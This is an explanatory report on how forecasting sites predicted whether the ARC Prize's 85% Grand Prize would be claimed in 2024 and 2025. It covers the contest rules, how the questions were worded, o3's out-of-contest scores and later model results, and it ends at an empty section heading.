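# Forecasts on whether the ARC Prize's 85% Grand Prize would be claimed, 2024 to 2025

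## What an entry had to do to win the Grand Prize

The ARC Prize is a yearly contest for AI programs that solve abstract grid puzzles. In 2024 and 2025 its organisers offered a Grand Prize for a program that solved 85% of a hidden set of puzzles with a small, fixed amount of computing. The program's makers also had to publish the code for anyone to use. The prize was $600,000 in 2024 and $700,000 in 2025. Users of three forecasting sites, Manifold, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, estimated whether and when a team would win it. No team did in either year. The winning scores were 53.5% in 2024 and 24.03% in 2025, when the puzzles were harder.

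A forecast about the Grand Prize was therefore narrower than a forecast about how well AI would do on the puzzles, because the winning entry also had to meet the contest's rules. OpenAI's o3 model passed 85% on puzzles of this kind in December 2024, but outside the contest, and the rules would have excluded it.

### The puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. They later became ARC-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), and the original collection is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and that puzzles have a median of three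 example pairs.

Here is a toy puzzle, much easier than the real ones, with digits for colours and 0 for the background:

```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
1 0 0     1 0 0       0 2 0     0 2 0       0 0 0
0 0 0  →  1 0 0       0 0 0  →  0 2 0       0 0 3  →  ?
0 0 0     1 0 0       0 0 0     0 2 0       0 0 0
```

In both examples, a coloured cell in the top row spreads down its column. In the test, the coloured cell, a 3, sits in the middle row, which allows two reasonable answers. The rule could be that colour runs downward, so the 3 spreads only to the bottom cell, or that colour fills its whole column, so the top cell turns to 3 as well. The solver may submit both answers, because the contest allows two attempts at each test grid. In the post that launched the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) gave this kind of ambiguity as one reason for allowing two. To earn any credit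 for the grid, one of the attempts has to match the answer in every cell.

Two human testers scored 97% and 98% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The best score by a program was 20% in 2020 and had risen to about 33% by the start of 2024.

For the 2025 contest the organisers switched to a new collection of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in the same format, partly because brute force had worked on many of the old ones. No single program in the 2020 contest had scored above 20%, but Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) note in *ARC-AGI-2* that the year's entries together had solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by searching through enormous numbers of candidate programs. Another reason was that the same 100 hidden puzzles had been used in four contests. Entrants had seen an estimated 10,000 scores on them, and each score revealed a little about the puzzles. The new puzzles tend to combine several rules.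 In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of matching shape.

The 2024 scores were not a usable baseline for forecasting the 2025 contest, because the benchmark had changed from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2. The program that won in 2024 scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but ARC Prize's launch post listed it at 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Why the bar stood at 85%

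Chollet and Mike Knoop, then head of AI at the software company Zapier, set up the prize in June 2024 and funded it themselves. In January 2025 they turned it into a non-profit foundation, with Greg Kamradt, who had helped run the first contest, as president (ARC Prize, 2025).

The 85% threshold has no very deep justification. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, was not sure where the number came from. Mitchell quotes the organisers' explanation that 85% is high enough to call the benchmark solved but "low enough to acknowledge it is imperfect". Mitchell also connects it with a 2021 New York University study in which paid online workers tried forty ARC puzzles and, on average, about 84% of the workers solved each puzzle. Those forty came from the easier training puzzles, so 84% probably overstates how well people would do on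 the harder ones that decide the contest.

ARC Prize then kept the 85% threshold for ARC-AGI-2, but it compared differently with human performance. The organisers tested the new puzzles on more than 400 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved. The launch post gave the average tester's score as 60%. In their later technical report, Chollet and colleagues wrote that testers had solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. So in 2025 a program had to do much better than a typical individual, but no better than a group of people pooling their answers.

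### The conditions of entry

Teams uploaded their programs to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, which ran them on its own machines without an internet connection. That alone ruled out the leading commercial models, as ARC Prize (2025) explained on the competition page, because GPT, o3 and Claude can be reached only through an API, an online connection to their makers' servers. Teams could use only models whose files they could upload. ARC Prize kept a separate leaderboard for systems that needed the internet or more computing power, but a score there won no part of the Grand Prize.

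The uploaded model also had to be small and quick. In 2025 the machine had four L4 graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and a run could last 12 hours. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B, an open model released well after the 2025 contest, can produce about 21 million tokens (word fragments) in 12 hours on that hardware, or some 62,000 for each test grid. This is enough for one long stretch of reasoning per grid, but not for a second attempt of the same length.

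Teams also had to release all the code they had written under a licence that gives up practically all rights, such as CC0 or MIT-0. Anything they borrowed from others had to carry at least an ordinary open-source licence. In 2024, teams could see their scores before deciding whether to publish. MindsAI had the highest score that year, 55.5%, but chose to keep its code private and so took no prize. For 2025, ARC Prize required teams to publish before they learned their official final scores.

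Only the score on the private evaluation set counted towards the Grand Prize. ARC Prize shows the puzzles in this set to only a few trusted parties. The organisers use a second hidden collection, the semi-private evaluation set, to test commercial models, because testing a model through an API means sending the puzzles to another company's servers. ARC Prize asks those companies to agree to retain no data, but it accepts that the semi-private puzzles may leak.

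In 2024 the live Kaggle leaderboard showed scores on the private set, so anyone could see how far the leader was from 85%. The leaderboard switched to the semi-private set in 2025, and ARC Prize reported private scores once, after the contest had closed. The organisers had matched the ARC-AGI-2 sets so that people's average accuracy on them differed by no more than one percentage point. A semi-private score was therefore a fair guide to the private one, unless a team had tuned its program to the leaderboard.

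| | 2024 contest | 2025 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 11 June to 10 November | 26 March to 3 November |
| Puzzle set | ARC-AGI-1, 100 private puzzles | ARC-AGI-2, 120 private puzzles |
| Hardware | One P100 graphics processor | Four L4 graphics processors |
| Running time | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Grand Prize | $600,000 | $700,000 |
| Code published | Before a team could be named a winner | Before a team saw its final private score |

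Mitchell, writing a couple of months into the 2024 contest, put that year's Grand Prize at $500,000. The $600,000 in the table comes from the organisers' report after the contest closed.

Some smaller terms would have mattered if anyone had come close. Up to five teams could share the 2025 prize if they all cleared the bar by the end of the contest, and if nobody did, the money carried over to the following year. ARC Prize kept the final say over every award. It described the bar inconsistently, writing "at least 85%" in one place and requiring a score that "surpasses" 85% in another. With 120 puzzles, 85% is 102 puzzles' worth of credit, so a program could in principle have scored exactly 85%.

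### What a run could cost per puzzle

ARC Prize said the 2025 allowance was double that of 2024 and worth about $50 a run. Sources give three different figures for the amount per puzzle, and the highest is twelve times the lowest.

The $50 limit works out to about $0.21 a puzzle, because Kaggle ran each program on the semi-private and private sets together, 240 puzzles in all. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes this procedure, and an entrant's working notes from 2025, *Iteration 3. Ideal test-time training setup*, support it. The entrant's program finished the public evaluation puzzles in 4 hours but took 9 hours as a contest entry, because it had twice as many puzzles to solve. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report a similar figure for the winning entry, $0.20 a puzzle. eWeek's news report on the launch, *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly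 Raises the Bar for AI’*, gives the limit as about $0.42, which is $50 divided by the 120 private puzzles alone.

The third answer is ARC Prize's own. Its 2025 competition page made the Grand Prize conditional on 85% accuracy and "an approximate $2.5/task efficiency". Entrants cannot have worked under this limit, because a run at $2.50 a puzzle would have cost $300 for 120 puzzles and $600 for 240, and Kaggle's machine would have cut the program off long before it cost that much. The launch post doesn't include the figure and mentions only Kaggle's limits and the $50. It also includes a guess that a person could solve the puzzles for $2 to $5 each at best, which may be where the $2.50 came from. The discrepancy remains on the archived page, but it made no practical difference, since any program that finished within its 12 hours cost far less than $2.50 a puzzle.

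The hardware and the time limit constrained entrants. The dollar figures are rough estimates of what the machine time was worth. In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues valued a run at $10, which would make the 2025 allowance of $50 five times as large, not twice. But the launch post put the 2024 winner at $0.25 a puzzle, or $25 for 100 puzzles, which is half of $50. If that is the right comparison, programs in 2025 had twice the computing for 2.4 times as many puzzles, so they had less for each one, and the puzzles were harder.

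### The terms change in 2026

ARC-AGI-2 returned for one track of the 2026 contest, which opened on 25 March and closed to entries on 2 November. The rules on ARC Prize's overview page again barred internet access and required open licences and publication before entrants received private scores, but the prize terms changed. In March 2026 ARC Prize announced on its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page that this was the last year for ARC-AGI-2 in an official Kaggle contest, so the grand prize would go to the top score, whatever it was. First place was worth $425,000, subject to an interview and the open-source rules. Reaching 85% was now required only for a $200,000 bonus.

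By June the organisers had rewritten this. In the later version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, eight progress prizes share $275,000, and a Grand Prize of another $275,000 goes to the best written account of a solution, which judges mark on six criteria. The bonus for the first eligible program to score at least 85% falls to $150,000. The total is $700,000 in both versions. Under both, an unclaimed bonus carries forward to 2027, which seems inconsistent with the March announcement that the puzzle set was in its final year.

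Winning the Grand Prize therefore no longer depended on scoring 85%. In 2025 a team had to reach that score to win any of the $700,000. A year later a team could win the Grand Prize with a lower score, or reach 85% and win only a share of the bonus. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 four teams passed 85% on the private set and split the $150,000 bonus, which was all that at least some of them won.

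### How to read a price or a community prediction

Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money called mana (Ṁ). A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a trader who thinks the event is 25% likely should buy at Ṁ0.16 and stop at Ṁ0.25. Buying YES raises the price and buying NO lowers it, and the current price serves as the traders' joint probability. If a question has several possible answers, each has its own price. On Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*, for instance, traders at one point gave 33% to a winning score between 30% and 40%, and the site's "expected" score of 41.5% was the average of the ranges' midpoints, weighted by price. Metaculus users enter their own probabilities instead of buying shares, and earn points for accuracy. The community prediction on a yes-or-no question is a median of those probabilities that gives recent forecasts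 more weight. One user with an extreme view can hardly move the median, whereas one trader with plenty of mana can temporarily move the price in a market with little trading. On either site, a probability of 10% means that about one in ten questions at that level should resolve YES.

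## How the Grand Prize questions were worded

Any Manifold user can write a question, and the author usually decides how it resolves. The Grand Prize forecasts therefore depended on a few sentences that users wrote, often before they knew what ARC Prize would do next. ARC Prize replaced the puzzles in 2025 and rewrote the prize terms in 2026. Jacob Pfau, who wrote two of the questions, had set a fixed threshold in advance. Another author tied the outcome to whatever prize the organisers offered, and that question ended up with two clauses that could lead to opposite resolutions.

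### Jacob Pfau's questions

Pfau asked whether a team would claim the Grand Prize by the end of 2024 and, separately, by the end of 2025. The 2024 question was fairly easy to interpret because the prize had only one puzzle set and one threshold that year.

On 16 December 2024, Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* required a score of at least 85% on the private set of "Chollet's abstraction and reasoning corpus". Pfau added that if the organisers changed their requirements in 2025, "this question will not change". An earlier wording left it unclear whether a claim in 2024 would count, and Pfau corrected it after a trader asked.

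The title referred to claiming the prize, but the terms mentioned only a score. A team that kept its code secret, as MindsAI did in 2024, could reach the score without winning the prize. The terms also didn't say which version of the puzzles counted. Pfau had promised to keep the bar at 85%, but 85% would be much harder to reach on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. By 12 March 2025, about two weeks before ARC-AGI-2 came out, the title on Manifold included the words "v1, 2024 dataset", which made clear that the question was about ARC-AGI-1.

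Pfau's clause protected traders from a higher bar, but it couldn't make ARC Prize keep offering the old one. ARC Prize ran the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, so no official contest that year scored programs on the old private puzzles or offered a prize for solving them. Almost nobody else had access to those puzzles, so a team with a good enough program would have had to persuade ARC Prize to run it on them. If YES required an actual payment, the question was almost certain to resolve NO once the 2025 contest opened. If a score was enough, YES remained possible, but only with the organisers' help.

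A team that won the 2025 Grand Prize by scoring 85% on the harder puzzles would not have met the literal terms of the narrower title.

Some traders thought the switch was unfair to the contestants. Before ARC-AGI-2 was released, one wrote on Pfau's page that the organisers should at least have warned entrants "in fine print" that a harder set might come. Another, on the page of the January 2026 question, asked whether the prize now depended on passing 85% on the second version and added, "If so that's crap!" Many people had a stake in the switch. ARC Prize (2024) reports that 1,430 teams entered the first contest and that at least seven well-funded startups had shifted their priorities to ARC-AGI.

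People who objected when ARC Prize retired the puzzles had a point. In a 2024 update, ARC Prize had promised that if someone beat ARC-AGI privately, it would "keep the prize going until someone openly reproduces the work". An entrant could easily have taken this to mean that the target would stay in place until an open program reached it. ARC Prize had good reasons to retire the puzzles, which had already been used in four contests, three of them before the prize existed, but it did so while the best open program was still more than 30 points short of the target.

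### The January 2026 and January 2027 questions

The second author's two questions, Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* (as worded on 13 September 2025) and *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* (as worded on 17 June 2026), had the same text apart from the deadline. To resolve YES, each question required ARC Prize to announce and award "any portion" of the Grand Prize before the deadline. The winning entry had to score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2, or on a successor that ARC Prize had officially designated, during an official competition.

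The author added these terms after trading began. On 23 February 2025, the January 2027 question on Manifold had only a short description of the contest, with 85% "on the benchmark" as its goal and no resolution criteria. The later text mentions the release of ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, so the author must have written it after that date. The same is true of the January 2026 question, which was already trading on 12 March. Unlike traders on Pfau's question, anyone who had bought YES early with ARC-AGI-1 in mind now held a bet on much harder puzzles.

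The January 2026 question was also originally set to close to trading on 31 December 2024, a year before the deadline. When a trader thought this was a mistake, the question's author replied that it was deliberate, because people should predict the result a year ahead. The author evidently relented, since the page listed a closing date of 1 January by September 2025.

Both questions wrongly put the Grand Prize at $1 million. ARC Prize explained in January 2025 that $1 million was the whole 2024 prize pool, of which the Grand Prize was $600,000. The 2025 Grand Prize was $700,000. The mistake probably did no harm. Taken literally, the terms could never have led to YES, because no $1 million Grand Prize existed, but no sensible person would have insisted on that reading. If the $1 million meant the whole pool, "any portion" of it would include the $50,000 that ARC Prize paid to the five best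 teams in 2024, none of which came near 85%, but the 85% requirement rules out that reading.

### How the 2026 rules set two clauses against each other

A more serious problem was that a clause about future changes set no minimum score. If ARC Prize published a new test or altered the threshold, the deciding event would be "the first public, binding commitment to pay out" the prize "labelled the ARC Grand Prize", or the payout itself. The clause before it, under the heading "Primary rule", required 85%.

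Each question contained both clauses. ARC Prize kept the 85% threshold in 2025, so no conflict arose while the January 2026 question was open. The March 2026 rules dropped the threshold for the grand prize, and ARC Prize described the $500,000 for the five best entries as guaranteed.

If ARC Prize had changed the threshold and then paid the prize for a top score of 60%, the January 2027 question would resolve NO under its primary rule, because 60% is below 85%, but YES under its clause on future changes, because the prize was paid under the new threshold.

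A trader could have gone further and argued in March, before the contest opened, that the question should already resolve YES. The clause requires only a public and binding commitment to pay, and ARC Prize had just publicly guaranteed the money. This reading is probably too literal, since first place depended on an interview and on open code, the money was listed under the heading "Top Score Award", and it is doubtful that a web page is binding. Still, the question's text does not clearly rule it out.

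By June, ARC Prize had posted revised rules that made the label clearer but weakened its connection with scores, because the Grand Prize now went to the best written account of a solution. A clear account of a program that solved 40% of the puzzles could have won it. If dropping a threshold counts as altering it, that award would also have resolved the question YES under the second clause.

By then, another prize had the same name. The 2026 contest had a separate track for ARC-AGI-3, in which programs explore interactive environments instead of completing grids, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* lists a $700,000 Grand Prize for a score of 100%. If ARC-AGI-3 was an "officially designated successor", a program that scored 90% on it would have met the accuracy figure in the primary rule without winning a Grand Prize.

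The wording of the January 2027 question doesn't settle which clause should have prevailed. The heading "Primary rule" favours the 85% requirement, but the second clause describes payment as the condition that "remains" after a change, which suggests that payment was always the real test. A third question by the same author, Manifold's *In what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?*, also favours payment. On 7 February 2026 its terms described the prize as "presently defined" by a score of 85%, and said that after any change the answer would be the first year in which ARC Prize paid it or made a binding announcement that it would. Those terms treat 85% as part of a description of the prize that can go out of date, so it can't conflict with the payment condition. The author probably meant the same thing in the January 2027 question and drafted it less carefully.

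At least one trader read the question the other way. With eight months left, around the end of April 2026, an account with a robot symbol beside its name bet NO on the January 2027 question and put the chance of YES at about 12%. All the reasons it gave on Manifold were about how hard it was to reach 85%: the best open program within the contest's limits had scored 24%, and even commercial models without those limits reached only about 77%. The trader did not mention the payout clause, although ARC Prize had by then dropped the threshold for its top prize. A trader who thought paying that prize was enough for YES should have been close to certain of that outcome.

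When four teams passed 85% in December 2026, ARC Prize ranked Yi-Chia Chen first at 91.25%. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Chen won the Grand Prize. A Grand Prize awarded before January for an entry above 85% satisfies both clauses, so nobody had to choose between them.

### Questions about who would win, or only about scores

The Manifold user Tossup asked, *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by an LLM?* On 14 December 2025 the question had no fixed deadline for a claim. It would stay open until ARC Prize awarded the prize or shut the contest down, so a year without a claim would not resolve it NO. Under the question's rules, an LLM (large language model) could write out its reasoning before answering, but it could not rely on substantial extra machinery such as a search through many branching lines of reasoning. Tossup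 allowed any training method, however novel, as long as the model then ran in the standard way.

That distinction between training and running a model fitted the contest badly. Chollet and colleagues credit part of the progress in 2024 to test-time training, in which a program keeps adjusting its model while it works on the hidden puzzles, so training and running happen together. If such a program had won, the question's outcome would have depended on Tossup's "best judgement", which the terms reserved for ambiguous cases.

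The Metaculus questions on ARC are about scores, not the Grand Prize. *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* covers any AI that reaches that score, and *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) covers the top score on the public leaderboard on 31 August 2025. An entry could lead that leaderboard and still be far from winning the Grand Prize.

### Four imagined events

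The table shows how the wording would apply to four events that did not happen exactly as described, assuming each fell within the question's deadline. The January 2026 and January 2027 questions share a column because their terms were the same. The table omits Pfau's end-2024 question because its deadline passed before the puzzles or the prize terms changed.

| Imagined event | Pfau's question for the end of 2025 | January 2026 and January 2027 questions | "In what year" question |
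|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial model scores 90% through an API | NO | NO | Does not count |
| A Kaggle entry scores 86%, but the team keeps its code secret | Probably NO | NO | Does not count |
| An open program scores 86% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025 | Probably YES, if ARC Prize ran it on the private set | NO | Does not count |
| ARC Prize pays the Grand Prize for a top score of 60% | NO | Disputed: NO under the primary rule, YES under the payout clause | Counts |

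A commercial model would not meet the terms of any of the Grand Prize questions, because it could neither be run on the private test nor win the money. For such systems, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* offers only help with the cost of checking a result. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote another question on Manifold to cover these systems, which allowed models used through an API.

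The secret Kaggle entry is harder to judge under Pfau's terms, which mention a score but not open code. The title, however, is about claiming the prize, and ARC Prize had publicly required published code from the start, so a team that refused to publish would not have qualified. The makers of the open program on ARC-AGI-1 would have met every requirement of the 2024 prize and missed the money only because ARC Prize no longer offered it, which is the kind of change Pfau's clause was meant to neutralise. A strict reader could still answer NO, because nobody can claim a prize that no longer exists.

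## High scores from o3 and other systems that could not enter

On 20 December 2024, six weeks after the first contest closed, OpenAI presented o3, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize had tested a preview version on ARC-AGI-1, and its best score was 87.5%, more than 30 percentage points above any score on Kaggle. Whether this score counted as reaching 85% depended on each forecasting question's terms, and three questions with similar titles received different answers.

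### The test of 20 December 2024

ARC Prize ran o3 on the 100 semi-private puzzles at two compute settings that OpenAI had chosen. In the low-compute run, o3 produced 6 samples (separate attempts) per puzzle and scored 75.7%. In the high-compute run, it produced 1,024 samples per puzzle and scored 87.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the high-compute run used about 172 times as much compute as the other. Per puzzle, o3 used about 335,000 tokens at the low setting and 57 million at the high one. ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 worked, but guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning while some kind of evaluator judged which ones looked promising.

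The low-compute run cost less than the $10,000 allowed on ARC-AGI-Pub, ARC Prize's separate leaderboard for systems outside the Kaggle limits, and took first place there by a wide margin. Two days earlier, ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) had listed the top score as 53.6%, from a system by the software entrepreneur Jeremy Berman. Berman's system had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 Python functions for a puzzle, tested them on the example pairs and used the best to generate new versions. Claude on its own scored 14%.

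The high-compute run, the only one above 85%, cost far too much even for ARC-AGI-Pub.

### What o3 cost per puzzle

OpenAI had not announced a price for o3, so ARC Prize estimated one and later used the prices of other OpenAI models. Its estimates rose tenfold and then fell most of the way back, although the number of tokens never changed. The table shows what o3's tokens on the semi-private puzzles would cost at each price.

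| Price per million tokens | Low-compute run (75.7%) | High-compute run (87.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024: about $60 | $20 a puzzle | $3,400 a puzzle |
| March 2025: about $600, the price of o1-pro | $200 a puzzle | $34,000 a puzzle |
| December 2025: $80, the price of o3-pro | $27 a puzzle | $4,560 a puzzle |

ARC Prize at first withheld the cost of the high-compute run. The $60 comes from the low-compute run on the 400 public evaluation puzzles, which took 111 million tokens and cost $6,677. Willison (2024) copied down that cost on the day in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. ARC Prize's table now gives $66,772 for the same run, evidently because nobody updated the row after March 2025.

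Published estimates of the high-compute cost vary for the same reason. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reported that the estimate had been revised from about $3,000 to about $30,000 a puzzle. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues gave $200 a puzzle for the low-compute run and $20,000 for the high-compute one. These figures don't quite match, because 172 times the compute would bring $200 to about $34,000. At the March price, the low-compute run would have cost about $20,000 in total, twice the limit of the leaderboard it had topped. The December 2025 figures are probably the best available, but they are based on the price of a different model.

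### The Grand Prize conditions that o3 failed

o3 failed nearly every condition of the Grand Prize, starting with the date, which fell between the two contests. ARC Prize had also used the semi-private puzzles, whereas only a score on the private set could win. OpenAI had not released the model's files, so nobody could have uploaded o3 to Kaggle and run it there without an internet connection. Nor had OpenAI published the code under an open licence.

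o3 also far exceeded the computing limit. At the December 2025 prices, its low-compute run cost about 130 times the 2025 allowance of $0.21 a puzzle, and its high-compute run cost about 22,000 times the allowance. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* spreads the allowance over 120 puzzles instead of 240, which would halve both ratios.

Having o3's model files would not have helped a Kaggle team much. For 100 puzzles, o3 used 33.5 million tokens at its low setting and 5.7 billion at its high setting. Even the much later Qwen3.8-27B can produce only about 21 million tokens in a full run on the 2025 machine.

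The low-compute run also fell more than nine points short of the 85% accuracy threshold. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, which was within the rules because Kaggle teams could train on them too.

ARC Prize left the prize open. ARC Prize promised to keep running the contest "until a high-efficiency, open-source solution scoring 85% is created".

### One result and three forecasting questions

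In July 2024, Metaculus opened question 26513, on the year an AI would score at least 85% on Chollet's corpus. Only four people made forecasts, too few to reveal much about Metaculus users in general. Their median was 8 July 2026, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from June 2025 to March 2028. The question resolved to 20 December 2024, the day of the o3 announcement and six months before that range began.

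Question 28665, Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), opened that October and attracted 19 forecasters. On 19 November 2025, eleven months after the o3 test, it was still open, with an estimate of 18 June 2026. The titles don't explain the difference, since both set a bar of 85% on the same benchmark and neither mentions cost, hidden puzzles or open code. Either the detailed terms differed or the people responsible for resolving the questions judged o3 differently. A forecaster who had answered "mid-2026" to both would have been about eighteen months late on one but, as of November 2025, could still have been right on the other.

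Ryan Greenblatt's Manifold question, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, allowed any use of an API up to a cost of roughly $10,000. Greenblatt would date a success from the first report of the method, and would exclude systems whose semi-private scores showed that they had heavily overfit to the public puzzles. The question covered the 400 public evaluation puzzles, on which o3 scored 91.5% at high compute and 82.8% at low compute.

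The answer for the start of 2025 resolved NO. A commenter had pointed out that o3 passed 85% but was "well above the cost constraints". Greenblatt had acknowledged in the terms that it was unclear how to treat a private model with no known price, as o3 was. That uncertainty hardly mattered for the high-compute run, which used 9.5 billion tokens on the public puzzles. OpenAI would have had to charge about $1 per million tokens to keep the run under $10,000. The low-compute run was under the limit at the price ARC Prize first used, but it missed 85% by 2.2 points, or about nine puzzles out of 400.

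Traders on Greenblatt's question seem to have expected the remaining gap to close quickly. In October 2025 they put the chance of success by the start of 2026 at 82%, while Pfau's question about the Grand Prize itself, which also required a score of 85%, stood at 12%.

### Why o3 was a poor guide to the 2025 contest

On 20 December 2024, it would have been reasonable to expect an open imitation of o3 to win the prize within a year. ARC Prize hoped the 2025 contest would encourage one. It also reported that a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle programs could already score 81% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, although no single entry had come close.

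The same post, however, announced that ARC-AGI-2 would launch alongside the 2025 contest and replace the old puzzles. Early tests suggested that o3 might score under 30% on the new puzzles even at high compute.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse than 30%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at its medium setting, for $2.52 a puzzle. It was a different model from the December preview. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, given it less computing per answer and not trained it directly on ARC. Those changes probably explain why it scored only 53% on ARC-AGI-1. The drop from 53% to 2.9% happened because the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were much harder for it, since the model and the setting were the same for both scores.

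More reasoning didn't clearly help. At the high reasoning setting, the released o3 returned answers for only 15 of the 120 semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and solved 6% of those, or about one puzzle. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because o3 had returned too few answers. Even the 6% may overstate o3's ability, since the puzzles it finished first tended to be easier.

### Commercial models catch up on ARC-AGI-2

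Commercial models then improved quickly. In December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the best verified commercial model, at 37.6% for $2.20 a puzzle. The startup Poetiq scored higher with a "refinement loop" around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in which a program prompts the model for a solution, checks it, returns feedback and repeats. The loop raised Gemini's score from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to about $31 a puzzle.

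Later that month OpenAI's GPT-5.2 nearly matched Poetiq's accuracy at a sixteenth of the cost. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, it scored 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle, while ARC Prize's human testers had received $5 a puzzle plus a fee for showing up.

The 2026 scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists no costs. The one price given with them comes from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

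| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 (medium) | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54% | about $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (X-High) | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | not listed |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | not listed |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | $0.04 |
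| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | not listed |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | not listed |

No commercial model in the table had reached 85% by the end of 2025, so even unlimited access to the best of them would probably not have been enough to win during the 2025 contest. By June 2026 the best closed models had passed 85%, but the contest's rules kept them from the prize money.

### The accuracy gap and the efficiency gap

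In its December 2025 review, ARC Prize said two gaps separated the best systems from the Grand Prize. It considered the accuracy gap now mainly an engineering problem, because teams with enough money and effort could reach 85% by improving existing methods. It said the efficiency gap, between what those methods cost and what Kaggle allowed, still needed "science and ideas". The figures at the time made this plausible. Poetiq's 54% cost about 150 times the Kaggle allowance per puzzle, and the program that won the 2025 contest within that allowance scored less than half as high.

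ARC Prize was right about accuracy, since Claude Fable 5 passed 85% six months later. Efficiency is harder to judge. By the end of July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, a Chinese model that anyone could download, scored higher than Poetiq's system had, for roughly one eight-hundredth of the price. It cost $0.04 a puzzle, well under the $0.21 that Kaggle's machine time was worth. But a low price on a company's servers doesn't mean that a model will fit on Kaggle's machine, which has four graphics processors with 96 gigabytes of memory between them. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which does run on that machine, scored 42.4% in ARC Prize's testing in August.

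Four teams closed the rest of the gap within the Kaggle limits by December 2026. That was faster than ARC Prize's claim of missing science might suggest, but it doesn't refute the claim, because the teams may well have needed new ideas.

### Had the models already seen ARC?

ARC-AGI had been public since 2019, and some of the improvement may have come from models learning about the benchmark itself. ARC Prize found an example while testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer. The testers gave the model each puzzle as rows of digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours those digits stand for in ARC.

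This is good evidence that Google's training data contained a lot of ARC material, but it is not evidence that the model had seen the hidden puzzles, because the colour code is public. ARC Prize worried that the hidden puzzles were similar enough to the public ones that a model trained on a lot of public ARC data would have an advantage on both. It believed this was happening on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but could not tell whether the companies had intended it or how many points it added.

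The same doubt applies to o3. When ARC Prize published the December 2024 scores, it had not tested a version of o3 without the ARC training. The released o3, which OpenAI had not trained directly on ARC, scored far lower, but it also used less computing power, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the ARC training helped.

The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports a related complaint about Poetiq's refinement loop. An observer objected that the method was specific to ARC and might not carry over to practical work. Poetiq replied that the puzzle solver was specialised but that the broader system behind it was for general use.

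These objections are important for judging general reasoning from an ARC score, but much less so for forecasting the Grand Prize, because the rules let teams specialise as narrowly as they liked. The winning program of 2025, for example, relied heavily on synthetic training puzzles.

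## Contest results, market prices and how accurate the forecasts were

When each contest closed, forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave a winning score of 85% or more a 1% chance, and no entry came close in either year. In 2024, however, they were almost certain what the winning score would be, and they were wrong. A year ahead, Manifold traders put the chance of a Grand Prize in 2025 at about 50%, and one of their questions was still at 9% after entries had closed.

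The Brier scores below measure the size of these errors. On a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with YES as 1 and NO as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. If a question has several possible answers, the score is the sum of the squared errors on all of them, and the worst possible score is 2.

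### 2024: the leader was not the winner

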